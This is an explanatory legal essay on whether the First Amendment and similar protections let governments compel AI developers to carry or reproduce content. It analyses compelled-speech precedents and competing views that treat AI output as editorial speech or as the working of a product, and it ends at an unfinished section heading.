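# Whether AI developers can be compelled to publish or reproduce content

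## What it means to compel an AI developer's content

A government compels speech when its law makes a person or company express something they would rather not. Schoolchildren, motorists, newspapers and tobacco companies have gone to court over such laws. More recently, governments, campaigners and scholars have proposed similar requirements for AI developers, the companies that train AI models and decide how they behave. Developers would have to accept certain material, give certain answers, carry official messages or publish facts about their models.

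In the United States, where most of the litigation is, the main obstacle to proposals to compel AI developers to publish or reproduce content is the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Other legal systems have similar protections. The Supreme Court of Canada interprets that country's guarantee of free expression to include a right to say nothing, and in 2018 the UK Supreme Court ruled in favour of a Northern Irish bakery that had refused to decorate a cake with a message supporting gay marriage.

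### Where a developer can shape an answer

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. The developer chooses a huge body of text and trains the model on it to predict what words come next. People or other models then rate sample answers, and the developer trains the model further, often with reinforcement learning, to give the kind of answers that score well. After training, the developer can still write instructions that the model receives with every conversation, connect it to a search tool that retrieves documents for it to use, and run filters that block questions or answers.

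Lawyers disagree about how much of what developers do counts as expression. At a panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argued that developers make expressive choices throughout, from the training data to whether the assistant has a sense of humour and how firmly it pushes back when a user is wrong. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thought that some of what developers do is expressive and a lot of it is not, and that the hard part is telling which is which. None of these methods fixes the exact wording of a model's output (what it produces in reply to a user), which is one reason people disagree about whether the developer said it.

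### Five kinds of compulsion

The phrase "forcing AI companies to publish" lumps together demands that apply at different points in this process and burden the company in different ways.

A government might require a developer to include outside material in a model's training data or search index. For example, a state might order that every assistant with a search tool include all local newspapers in its index. The order would add to the sources the model can draw on without dictating any particular answer. Cable operators have long had a similar duty. New York requires them to set aside channels for the public, free of charge and first come, first served, as the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019).

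Requiring specified answers goes further, because the government then partly determines the output. In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Brown (2026) imagines a government that suspects chatbots of liberal bias and orders companies to make their political information reflect diverse viewpoints. A more direct law would prescribe the exact wording of an answer.

A government could require a developer to attach an official message to a model's answers without changing the answers themselves. For example, a health ministry could require a banner with its own advice under every answer about vaccines. Whether the banner names the ministry may matter a good deal. In 1995, tobacco companies successfully challenged a law in the Supreme Court of Canada that made them print health warnings without attribution.

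A duty to publish facts about a model, such as an assessment of its risks, concerns the product and doesn't affect the model's conversations. Some lawyers would still call this compelled speech. *AI & the First Amendment* (2026), a set of slides for a Kentucky legislative committee, lists risk assessments under compelled speech, along with labels, notices and digital watermarks.

Finally, a government might want a developer to do work it objects to. A defence ministry that has bought access to a model may want to use it to sort surveillance footage of civilians, and the developer may refuse. Ordering the developer to go ahead seems more like forcing a contractor to do a job than dictating a text, though the developer could reply that the order still compels content because a language model works by writing.

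### Whom the First Amendment binds

The First Amendment restricts the government and leaves private companies free to limit speech on their own services, a principle lawyers call the state action rule. A user who feels censored because an assistant declined to discuss a study, or summarised it in a way the user thinks is slanted, therefore has no constitutional claim.

*Halleck* shows how firm the rule is. Two producers made a film critical of the private nonprofit that ran Manhattan's public access channels. The nonprofit showed the film but eventually barred the producers from its facilities after a falling-out. Their case was about as strong as one against a private body can be, since the city had chosen the nonprofit to run the channels and the state regulated it heavily. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four. A private body counts as the state only in a few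 circumstances, such as when it performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, and hosting other people's speech is not such a function. A licence, a government contract or even a monopoly does not by itself make a private body a state actor. On that reasoning, an AI developer would not become one by growing very large or being heavily regulated.

The majority added that state law could still limit the nonprofit's choices, provided the law was constitutional. So people who want an assistant to say more have to go to a legislature. But a law is government action, so the developer can then invoke the First Amendment. *Freedom of Speech* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) explains that the amendment covers laws that compel speech as well as laws that restrict it. In nearly every US dispute over compelling AI content, the user has a grievance, but if anyone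 has a constitutional right, it is the company.

### The right not to speak

That right comes from a wartime dispute over saluting the flag. In January 1942, West Virginia's Board of Education ordered pupils and teachers to salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance. Schools expelled children who refused, and their parents faced fines of up to $50 and jail terms of up to thirty days. A group of Jehovah's Witnesses, who consider the flag a graven image forbidden by the Book of Exodus, sued. The U.S. Supreme Court's *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943) struck down the rule and overruled the Court's decision three years earlier to uphold a similar one.

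Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote for the majority, asked whether the state could impose the salute on anyone, rather than resting the decision on religion, since many people outside the faith objected too. He judged that power separately from the merits of the pledge, because officials who could prescribe a creed could also change it. In the opinion's most famous line, he wrote that no official, "high or petty", may lay down an orthodoxy on questions of opinion, including politics and religion. Schools could still teach history and civics, but they could not make a child declare a belief. Jackson also pointed out that the children's refusal took nothing away from anybody else. A company whose assistant answers health questions for millions of people might find it harder to say the same of its own refusals.

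*Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) extended the right to refuse to recite a message to cover refusing to carry one. New Hampshire stamped "Live Free or Die" on its licence plates and made it a crime to cover the words. George Maynard, another Jehovah's Witness, taped over them, faced three prosecutions in five weeks, refused to pay the fines and spent 15 days in jail. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state had turned the Maynards' car into a "mobile billboard" for its ideology. New Hampshire argued that the motto helped police pick out passenger cars, but the pattern of letters and numbers on the plates already did that. The state's other aim, promoting state pride and individualism, could not outweigh a person's right to refuse to carry its message.

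The majority in *Wooley* also spoke of a right "to refrain from speaking at all". The phrase comes from Justice Frank Murphy's separate opinion in *Barnette*, which made an exception for duties necessary to orderly government, such as giving evidence in court. The *Wooley* majority left out that exception.

Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought the majority had overlooked what was wrong with the flag salute. In his view, the First Amendment applies only when the state puts a citizen in the position of asserting a message as true. A driver with a state plate does not do that, he argued, and neither does an atheist who spends a coin stamped "In God We Trust." The majority answered that people associate a car with its driver, while money circulates and doesn't have to be displayed.

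Under that argument, AI output could resemble either case. A sentence that the assistant delivers in its own voice is close to the pledge, while a box with a ministry's logo on it is closer to the licence plate, and Rehnquist would presumably have allowed it. Both cases also concerned individuals with religious consciences, which a company lacks, but the Court has given businesses comparable protection in decisions about newspapers and online platforms.

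### Content, viewpoint and the levels of scrutiny

A court can uphold a law that compels speech if the government's reasons are good enough. How strictly the court examines those reasons depends largely on whether the law is content based, meaning that it applies because of the topic or message of the speech. For concerts in a park, a ban on political songs would be content based, but a volume limit would not. The most serious form of content discrimination is viewpoint discrimination, in which the government treats speech differently according to the opinion expressed, for example by allowing only songs that praise the mayor. Judges sometimes strike down viewpoint-based laws without applying the usual test.

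The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress on legal questions, sets out the main levels of review:

- Strict scrutiny usually applies to content-based laws. The government must prove that it is pursuing a compelling interest, such as national security or the well-being of children, by the least restrictive means available. It rarely succeeds.
- Intermediate scrutiny usually applies to content-neutral laws and to restrictions on commercial speech, meaning advertising and the like. An important or substantial interest is enough, and the law may be somewhat broader than strictly necessary, so long as it does not burden substantially more speech than it needs to.
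- Rational-basis review applies where a law does not really regulate speech. The government need only show a reasonable connection between the law and some legitimate purpose.

When a law mainly regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally, the Supreme Court has sometimes used intermediate scrutiny and sometimes something close to rational-basis review, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Much of the argument over AI is about whether a law falls into that category.

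The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) made it harder for states to get lenient review of a speech restriction by calling it a regulation of professional conduct. Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, while allowing them to offer acceptance and support. The state called this a regulation of treatment, and the lower courts agreed and applied rational-basis review. The justices disagreed by eight votes to one, at least as the law applied to Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with clients. The test is whether the law regulates speech in the case at hand, whatever the state calls it, and Colorado's law allowed one view and forbade another. The majority also cited an earlier case in which California had tried to make pregnancy clinics give their clients certain statements. Making the clinics deliver the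 state's message regulated the content of their speech, and that reasoning applies directly to a law that makes a developer deliver such a message.

The majority repeated two exceptions. One is for laws that regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally. The other is for factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech, which courts review under a lenient standard known as the Zauderer test.

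The justices did not settle the fate of Colorado's law in *Chiles*. They sent the case back for strict scrutiny, though SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Court, thought they strongly hinted that the ban would fail. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* criticizes the decision, objecting that the Court had never before applied such a severe First Amendment test to a state's protection of children from harmful therapy. Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026) reports that two justices in the majority, Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a more viewpoint-neutral law might pose a harder question. Their view leaves an opening for anyone drafting a law about health answers.

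### The example statute

Consider a law that no legislature has passed:

> A developer that offers an AI assistant to the public must ensure that the assistant's answers to users' health questions reproduce the relevant findings of peer-reviewed research.

Peer review is the assessment of a research paper by other specialists before a journal publishes it. The example statute belongs mainly with the laws that require specified answers, although a developer would probably comply by having the assistant retrieve papers, which also brings in outside material. The statute applies to only one topic and does not stop the developer from adding that it disagrees. It does not specify who decides which findings are relevant when papers conflict, so a regulator or a judge would ultimately decide.

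Is it constitutional? That depends on whose speech, if anyone's, the output is.

If the answer is the developer's speech, the state is telling a speaker what to say on a subject, and strict scrutiny applies. The example statute would probably fail. Protecting health might well count as a compelling interest, but a court would ask why the state had not tried publishing the findings itself or paying for its own assistant. Defenders of the statute could say that it prescribes no conclusion and is therefore the more neutral kind of law that Kagan and Sotomayor had in mind. Opponents would reply that the published findings on a given question at a given time often favour one side, and a developer on the other side must still reproduce them.

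If a model's output is nobody's speech, only the operation of a machine, the example statute resembles a safety standard. A legislature could reasonably think peer-reviewed findings more reliable than what the model would otherwise produce, and rational-basis review requires little more than that. *Chiles* suggests that calling words a product does not make them one, but that case involved a person talking to clients, so the justices did not need to consider words without a human speaker.

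The model itself is unlikely to hold the right. Brown considers the possibility and concludes that systems which are probably not conscious and have no interests of their own should not have free-speech rights in their own name. Users are a stronger candidate. American courts recognise a right to receive information, and at the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel Barthold put it ahead of the companies' own rights, arguing that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though Aristotle has no First Amendment rights. This argument works better against a ban on certain answers than against the example statute, which gives users more information. Brown notes that a right to information can even support regulation, because some philosophers think it obliges the state to ensure that people are well informed. A user could still object that the required findings crowd out the answer they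 asked for, or that officials should not choose what they hear.

Alternatively, the reproduced findings might remain the researchers' speech, with the developer only transmitting them, as a cable company does with a channel it did not choose. A must-carry rule of that kind can qualify for intermediate scrutiny if it is content neutral. The example statute would have trouble qualifying because it covers only health and one class of source.

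American courts have not definitively decided whether chatbot conversations are protected speech. In April 2026, *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* (Miller, 2026) reported that lawsuits by victims' families could give the courts the chance to do so.

There are five main views of what governments may do. The first is that developers are editors, like newspapers, and no law can make them publish what they would leave out. The second is that a model's output is part of how a product works, so legislatures may regulate it for safety as they regulate other products. The third is that a powerful company that the public depends on for information owes the public access, much as a telephone company must serve every caller. The fourth, more modest view is that the state may not dictate answers but may require developers to publish facts about their models.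 The fifth is that the government may compel content only when it is the customer, because it can set terms for the AI it uses.

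## The view that developers are editors and cannot be made to publish

People who hold this view think that a developer who trains an assistant and decides how it behaves is doing an editor's job, and that a law dictating the assistant's answers is therefore as unconstitutional as one dictating a newspaper's front page. They rely on five Supreme Court decisions, none of them about AI. The Court gave much the same right of refusal to a newspaper, an energy company, the organisers of a parade, a web designer and, with some qualifications, the largest social media platforms.

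### From a newspaper to a news feed

In September 1972 the *Miami Herald* ran two editorials against Pat Tornillo, a teachers' leader who was running for the Florida House of Representatives. One accused him of "shakedown statesmanship". Tornillo demanded that the paper print his replies word for word. When it refused, he sued under a 1913 law that gave candidates the right to reply to any newspaper that attacked their character or record. The law required the paper to print the reply free, as prominently as the attack and in the same type, and made refusal a crime.

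Florida's Supreme Court upheld the law because it thought replies would help information reach the public. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974). Tornillo had argued that the law left the *Herald* free to say anything it wished. Chief Justice Warren Burger answered that an order to publish is as much a command as an order not to publish. He added that printing replies would cost the paper money and take space from other stories. Because criticising a candidate triggered the duty to print a reply, a cautious editor might also print less about elections. Burger concluded that the law would be invalid even without these burdens, because it intruded on the work of editors, who choose what goes into a paper and how to treat public issues, "whether fair or unfair".

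An assistant has no fixed number of column inches, so the point about space applies poorly to AI. The point about caution applies fairly well, because a developer could escape the example statute by having its assistant decline all health questions.

Twelve years later the Court applied similar reasoning to a company outside the news business. Pacific Gas and Electric sent more than three million customers a newsletter with their bills that mixed political editorials with energy-saving tips and recipes. A consumer group objected that customers should not have to pay for the company's politics. California's utilities commission decided that the spare room in the envelope, meaning whatever could be added without raising the postage, belonged to the customers. It let the group use that room four times a year for two years and required it to state that its messages were not the company's.

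In *Pacific Gas and Electric Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the company. The four justices who signed the main opinion thought ownership of the spare space in the envelope did not matter, because the company still had to deliver an opponent's views in its own envelope. If the group endorsed a slate of candidates, the company would have to respond or appear to agree. The commission had also chosen the group because it opposed the company. Applying strict scrutiny, the four accepted that the state might have a compelling interest in fair hearings on energy prices, but said it could serve that interest by making the company pay the group's reasonable costs. They rejected the argument that California could give customers a greater variety of views by burdening one speaker to help another.

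The Boston St Patrick's Day parade in *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995) barely had a recognisable outlook, unlike a newspaper or a company newsletter. Its organisers let in nearly everybody, from trade unions to advertisers, but turned away a gay and lesbian group that wanted to march with a message of pride. Massachusetts ordered them to admit the group. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the organisers, because every group that marches changes what the parade as a whole expresses. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Court stressed how little the organisers had excluded. A speaker doesn't need a single, clear message, and it keeps its right even if it leaves out only the few things it most dislikes. This matters for AI assistants because they will discuss almost anything.

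In *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023), the compelled party would have had to write the message as well as carry it. Lorie Smith, a Colorado web designer, wanted to make wedding websites, but not for same-sex couples. She expected the state to penalise her under its anti-discrimination law, so she sued before making any. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that Colorado could not force her to create expression she disagreed with. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, argued that the law governed whom a business must serve and left Smith free to decide what to sell. Colorado had already conceded, among other things, that the websites would be original and expressive and that Smith would work for gay clients on other projects. An AI developer would have to prove that its own work was original and expressive.

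### What the Court decided in *Moody*

The closest precedent for AI is *Moody*, which concerned two state laws from 2021. Texas barred social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly users from removing, demoting or disfavouring posts because of their viewpoint. Florida restricted moderation in other ways, for example by protecting posts about political candidates. NetChoice and another trade group challenged both laws. One federal appeals court held that Florida's law probably violated the platforms' right to edit. Another upheld the Texas law, reasoning that moderating posts is not speech.

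The justices set aside both judgments because neither court had identified everything its law covered and weighed the unconstitutional uses against the constitutional ones. That requirement had little to do with editing. It applied because NetChoice had asked the courts to strike down each law as a whole.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, nevertheless explained why Texas would probably lose if it enforced its law against Facebook's News Feed or YouTube's homepage. These platforms select, rank and label other people's posts according to written standards, and so create their own compilations. Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from the feed in one quarter of 2021. Kagan reasoned that the compilations are the platforms' own even though they accept most of what users submit and nobody takes them to agree with every post. Texas said it wanted to correct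 a slant in what platforms showed, and its governor had accused them of silencing conservatives. Kagan wrote that a state may not change what private speakers say in order to improve the balance of debate, so the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny.

It is debatable how much of this is binding. Six justices joined the part that sets out the principles, but only five joined the parts that apply them to Texas. National Review reported that Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with sending the cases back, dismissed much of the majority opinion as "nonbinding dicta", meaning remarks that the result did not require. The majority also did not consider direct messages, email filters or online marketplaces, and it did not choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny. In a footnote, it set aside feeds that give users whatever they seem to want without applying any standards of the platform's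 own.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* offers the narrowest reading, arguing that the majority treated platforms as expressive only when they enforce their own content guidelines. A developer might still qualify under that reading, since large developers publish rules for how their models should behave. But it would have to show that a given answer was related to those rules.

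Kagan also explained why some companies lose these cases. The Court once let California make a shopping mall admit people handing out leaflets, and it later upheld a law that made law schools admit military recruiters. In both cases, admitting the visitors did not alter any message expressed through the mall or the schools' recruiting service. Beyond objecting to the material, an AI developer must therefore show that carrying it would alter what the developer expresses through its assistant, as in the parade case.

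### Carrying the argument over to AI

Aswad (2026) notes in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* that legal scholars are divided on whether the First Amendment protects AI output at all. Those who think it does have disagreed about whose speech the output is. Salib (2024), who opposes protection, describes two earlier answers. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo attributed the output to the human programmers, while Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued that existing law does not rule out rights for sufficiently complex AI systems themselves.

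*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), written for the think tank TechFreedom, makes the fullest case for treating the developer as the editor. A model tends to reproduce the range of opinion in its training text, so a developer influences the opinions in the model's output by choosing that text. Barthold regards that choice as editorial, along with the later training and the guardrails against content such as hate speech and instructions for making weapons.

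As evidence that the public also sees developers as editors, Barthold points to early 2024, when Google's Gemini image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google, and Google changed the system. The episode shows that a developer can adjust a model's general tendencies and that people hold it responsible for them. But it also supports the other side, because Gemini produced pictures that Google had not foreseen and did not want, which seldom happens to an editor who reviews material before publishing it.

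xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, took this argument to court in April 2026, when it sued to block a Colorado law that requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. *The Problem With Telling AI What to Think*, from the free-market think tank R Street, summarises the complaint. The law exempts systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, so xAI argues that it favours one side of a political argument. The company describes every stage of development as editorial judgment, from the choice of data to the standing instructions a model receives. R Street adds that competing models give noticeably different answers to the same question, which it takes as a sign that their makers made different editorial choices.

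That last inference seems too quick. Two makes of car also handle differently because their engineers made different choices, but people don't regard a car's handling as an expression of opinion. The Colorado law is also an awkward test of the theory, because it targets systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. A credit score is very different from an opinion page, and the majority in *Moody* noted that a company can be expressive in one of its functions and not in another. The editorial argument is much stronger for a general-purpose assistant that people ask about politics and health.

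Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) argue more cautiously in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* that companies can use generative AI to produce speech that fits their own preferences and ideology, and that the First Amendment protects them when they do. They concede that it may be hard to say whether it also protects output that nobody at the company could have predicted, but they think courts may never need to answer that question because users have rights of their own.

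Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, regards the search for a human speaker as a distraction. Courts protect corporate speech, anonymous speech and computer code, as well as wordless acts such as burning a flag when the audience will understand the message. He argues that it would be odd to protect sentences that answer a question less than flag burning. This is a good argument that output can count as expression, but a weaker one that the expression belongs to the developer, because an anonymous pamphlet still has an author and the person burning the flag intends a message.

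### Approving an article and training a habit

Unlike an editor, who reads an article before it runs, a developer never sees the great majority of its assistant's answers. It trains general habits into a model, such as caution about drug doses, and the model later writes answers to questions that nobody at the company has read. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt about AI in a separate opinion in *Moody*, and a federal judge relied on it in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an early ruling on chatbot output.

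Barthold replies that courts have never required this kind of control. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, and no librarian knows every opinion on the shelves. A newspaper editor might run a piece on a hunch, as a favour to a friend or on the toss of a coin, and no judge would ask whether that was enough of a choice. Barthold argues that as long as a person made some choice at some point in the process, courts need only ask whether the finished product is expressive.

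He is probably right that judges would be bad at measuring how much choice is enough. His examples are less persuasive. Pollock could look at a canvas before he let anyone buy it, and every book in a library has an author who meant what they wrote. A social media feed is a better comparison, because software removes millions of posts that no employee has read, but the software is still carrying out the platform's written rules about what to remove. Some of an assistant's answers are similar. If a developer trains its model to recommend vaccination and the model does so, the answer expresses the company's view, regardless of who chose the words. But if the model gets a detail about a rare disease wrong, it is hard to see how the mistake expresses any view of the company's.

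The gap between the habits a developer trains and the sentences an assistant produces matters less for compelled content than for lawsuits over something an assistant has already said. In such a lawsuit, the developer must claim a sentence it never saw as its own. When a law requires a sentence, the developer can read it in advance and refuse, so it does not have to explain how it chose an answer it did not foresee. That refusal is as deliberate as the *Herald*'s, but deliberate refusal is not enough to win, since the law schools also deliberately refused the recruiters and lost.

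Another difficulty for this view is that users write half the conversation. Someone who asks an assistant for the case against homework will get it, and can then ask for the case in favour. Lyons answers with *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects violent video games even though the player takes part in the action and determines how it ends. The majority in *303 Creative* also thought Smith's websites were protected speech even though a couple's names and love story would have appeared beside her own work.

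Both answers are strongest where the company has written something itself. A game studio scripts its characters' lines and builds the world the player explores, and Smith would have designed every page. If a user pastes in a letter of complaint and asks for a politer version, the result is mostly the user's, and the developer looks more like the maker of a word processor. That does not help the government much, because a law that inserted a required paragraph into the letter would compel the user who signs it to speak. Volokh and colleagues count the user's right to speak among the reasons for protecting output.

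### The reader's right to receive information

The second half of this view is the user's right, which some versions put first. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) writes that readers who dislike technology companies can set aside the companies' rights and still object to government control of what an assistant tells them.

Barthold traces the right through several Supreme Court decisions. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a federal law let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. Corliss Lamont objected to having to request his copy of the *Peking Review*, and the Court struck the law down because requiring the postcard burdened the addressee's right to read. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), officers looking for evidence of illegal bookmaking in Robert Stanley's home found three pornographic films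 and arrested him for possessing obscene material. The Court overturned his conviction and said that the Constitution protects a right to receive information and ideas.

*Lamont* shows why this argument could work even if the developer is not a speaker. Foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights, as Barrett noted in *Moody*, so the *Peking Review*'s publisher in China presumably had none. Lamont won because of his own right as a reader. A court could likewise decide that nobody at an AI company is speaking and still strike down a law that keeps its model's answers from the people who asked for them.

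Barthold argues that pressure on a supplier can violate the rights of its customers. This answers a government that might claim users have a right only to the answers that remain after it has regulated the developer. Barthold relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), which involved a Los Angeles bookseller convicted of possessing an obscene book. The Court reasoned that if the law held booksellers responsible for every book in the shop, they would stock only what they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books as well.

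Critics think the argument assumes what it needs to prove. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares a model's output to a tree falling in a forest. Someone may hear the crash, but the crash is not speech, because nobody intended to communicate anything. Propagandists wrote the *Peking Review* and people made Stanley's films, so neither case settles what happens when the text has no author. Barthold admits that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as the counterpart of someone else's right to speak, and that *Stanley* depended partly on the privacy of the home. He also cites passages in which the justices treat information as valuable in itself, whatever its source.

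The precedents favor the critics, but a falling tree is a poor comparison for a model. Users understand, believe and act on the sentences a model produces, including those about their medication. A government that wanted to keep its citizens ignorant would have strong reason to control those sentences. If the right is meant to prevent that, the absence of an author seems a weak reason to withhold it.

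### When readers would gain from compulsion

*Lamont* and *Stanley* both concern a government restricting a reader's access to something he wanted. A law that compels content usually adds something, and readers may be better off with it. The Florida court upheld the right of reply for the readers' benefit. Tornillo's supporters told the Supreme Court that the First Amendment was a sword as well as a shield, meaning that it imposes duties on press owners as well as protecting them from the state. They quoted a 1945 decision applying antitrust law to the Associated Press, in which the Court said that freedom to publish is for all "and not for some".

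Some of the cases that proponents of this view cite also support compulsion. Barthold takes one description of the public's right to receive ideas from *Red Lion* (1969), in which the Court upheld a duty on broadcasters to give balanced coverage, though he considers the decision a disgrace. Lyons cites a 1976 ruling that Virginia could not stop pharmacists from advertising their prices, because the Court relied on the public's interest in the information. Consumers plausibly have a similar interest in learning what a developer has trained its assistant to avoid saying, which is an argument for disclosure.

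Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues that this tension has been growing for half a century. She says the Supreme Court once used the First Amendment mainly to keep information circulating, but since the 1970s has increasingly protected the autonomy of whoever does the editing. Mei agrees with Barthold that current doctrine protects AI-generated content and probably makes most rules on how platforms moderate unconstitutional. She thinks this is bad for democracy because companies can now use a guarantee meant to serve public debate to defeat laws with the same aim.

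Barthold calls the idea that the state should arrange a fair mix of voices "media socialism". He argues that readers need protection from the government, and that they lose it if officials may decide which additional views would be good for them. Justice Byron White made a similar point in his separate opinion in *Tornillo*. The press is not always accurate or fair, he wrote, but society has to accept the risk that some views will go unheard, because the alternative is for the government to censor what people read.

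That answer is hard to fault as a description of the law, but it depends on there being an editor. Tornillo lost because the *Herald* had a right to refuse him, and the leafleters at the shopping mall won because the mall was not expressing anything. If a court found that AI developers are not speakers, users could still invoke *Lamont* against a ban on certain answers. They would have much less to say against a requirement that only added material, since no editor would have a right to refuse it and some users would welcome the addition. R Street objects that users of a regulated model would receive only the government's version of its answers, which is a serious complaint about a law that rewrites answers but a weak one about a law that adds a note at the bottom. The reader's right therefore cannot fully replace the developer's as a defence against compelled content.

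### The verdict on the example statute

Courts that accepted this view would strike down the example statute. An assistant that answers questions about diet, drugs and vaccines according to its developer's standards would count as an expressive product, and the statute would make the developer include findings it might prefer to omit. Labelling the findings as the researchers' work would probably not help, because California's order failed despite the consumer group's disclaimer. It also would not matter that the developer could still add its own opinion, as the *Herald* could.

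The state's best argument would be its reason for acting. Texas lost because it wanted a different balance of opinion, but Kagan said in *Moody* that many other interests could justify regulating platforms, and protecting patients from bad advice is a more respectable aim than helping political allies. The statute would still face strict scrutiny, however, and the state could pursue its aim without making a company carry the message. That was one of the reasons California's order failed, and the statute would probably fail for the same reason.

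The developer would have this right even if it used it badly. Kagan said that platforms may remove, among other posts, those that discourage vaccination or promote phony treatments. The same freedom would protect an assistant whether it recommends vaccines that state officials distrust or ignores evidence that state officials follow.

Proponents allow some penalties after publication. White pointed out in *Tornillo* that a newspaper that can't be forced to print a reply may still have to pay for libel, and Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, expects defamation law and the other established exceptions to apply to AI output too. However, bad medical advice rarely defames anyone, so libel law would cover very little of what worries the drafters of the example statute.

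## The view that AI output is the working of a product

On the product view, nobody is speaking when an AI assistant answers a question, so its developer has no editorial right to defend. The assistant is a product like a car or a medicine, and legislatures may set standards for its answers as they do for brakes and doses. Supporters accept that the output reads like speech, but argue that speech needs a speaker who means to communicate something and that an assistant's answers have none. An August 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, called the view's appeal understandable, since courts may review a law much more strictly once they regard output as speech.

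### The search for a speaker

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, makes the fullest case for this view, by ruling out each possible speaker. He starts with the developer, whom he compares to the designer of *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player works as a border agent for a totalitarian state. The designer can include random events, but if they suggest that totalitarian rule is humane, the game no longer conveys the designer's message. Developers of large language models instead want a system that can discuss anything. A model can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, about which its engineers probably know nothing. It may also name a favourite Beatle who isn't theirs, and they won't regard that as a malfunction. Salib compares an answer that does match the developer's opinion to a stopped watch that happens to show the right time.

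Developers train values into their models, but Salib argues that this doesn't make the output the developers' own speech, since parents also teach values to their children. A girl whose mother has taught her to be kind may say that she loves Aunt Jennifer, whom the mother can't stand, and nobody would attribute the remark to the mother.

This view seems right about most of what an assistant produces, but it is less convincing where a developer has trained the model to take a particular position. A mother who drilled her daughter to recite one sentence about vaccines to every visitor would be speaking through her. Salib doubts that training can be so exact, because it instils broad values and styles rather than specific messages. How exact it can be is partly a technical question, and the answer probably varies by topic.

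Salib also argues that the user isn't the speaker. If someone asks for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo and the model puts cream in the sauce, which the traditional recipe leaves out, the user has not made a mistake about cooking. The poem becomes the user's speech only if they adopt it, say by posting it online. In Salib's account, the company isn't the speaker either, because a corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people in it. A newspaper company can resist censorship because its writers could, but an AI company has no speech right in a chatbot's sentence if none of its employees could claim the sentence as their own.

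Austin and Levy (2025), in *Speech Certainty*, rely instead on unpredictability, arguing that a speaker knows what they are saying when they say it. On their account, the programmer of a traditional program can be certain of its output, but the developer of a machine learning system cannot, so that output is not the developer's speech. Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms* describes a reply, that the randomness in these systems is itself a deliberate design choice. But a developer who chooses to include randomness has not chosen the particular output it produces.

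A bigger problem for Austin and Levy is that they apply their rule to search engines and social media as well as chatbots. Most large platforms now rank posts with machine learning, but the majority in *Moody* thought that feeds such as Facebook's were probably protected. A court could accept their rule only by reading *Moody* very narrowly.

Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik, writing in the *Washburn Law Journal* (2024), deny that output is expression of any kind. In an earlier version of their argument, as Salib reports it, a model only learns to produce text that statistically resembles its training data, so its output contains no ideas, thoughts or views. Salib agrees with their result but thinks they can't be so sure that output isn't expression. He argues that models form generalisations and apply them to problems that were not in their training data, which they could not do by mere copying.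 Speech also doesn't have to be original, since protesters chanting an old slogan are still speaking. He prefers to treat output as something very like speech whose source has no constitutional rights, as with a professor in Belgium. This argument is safer because it does not get weaker as models improve.

Companies' legal defences give the product view some further support. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger complained that the airline's chatbot had given misleading information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the Canadian tribunal rejected the idea. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely described him as an embezzler. OpenAI pointed to its warnings that the system makes mistakes, and a Georgia judge ruled in its favour, partly on that ground.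 It is awkward for a company to disclaim responsibility for its system's output and also claim an editor's right over it. Still, a company can warn that an answer may be wrong without admitting that nobody is speaking, just as a newspaper can print corrections and keep its right to choose its stories.

Courts could also treat protection as a matter of degree. In *A Free Speech Dilemma*, Mwafulirwa (2026) proposes that they ask how far humans still shape the output, considering factors such as how much of the training data people wrote and whether prompts meaningfully affect the result. He thinks today's chatbots have enough human input to be protected, but later systems might not. This test would work better in a lawsuit about one answer than in a challenge to a statute covering millions of answers.

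### Justice Barrett's doubt

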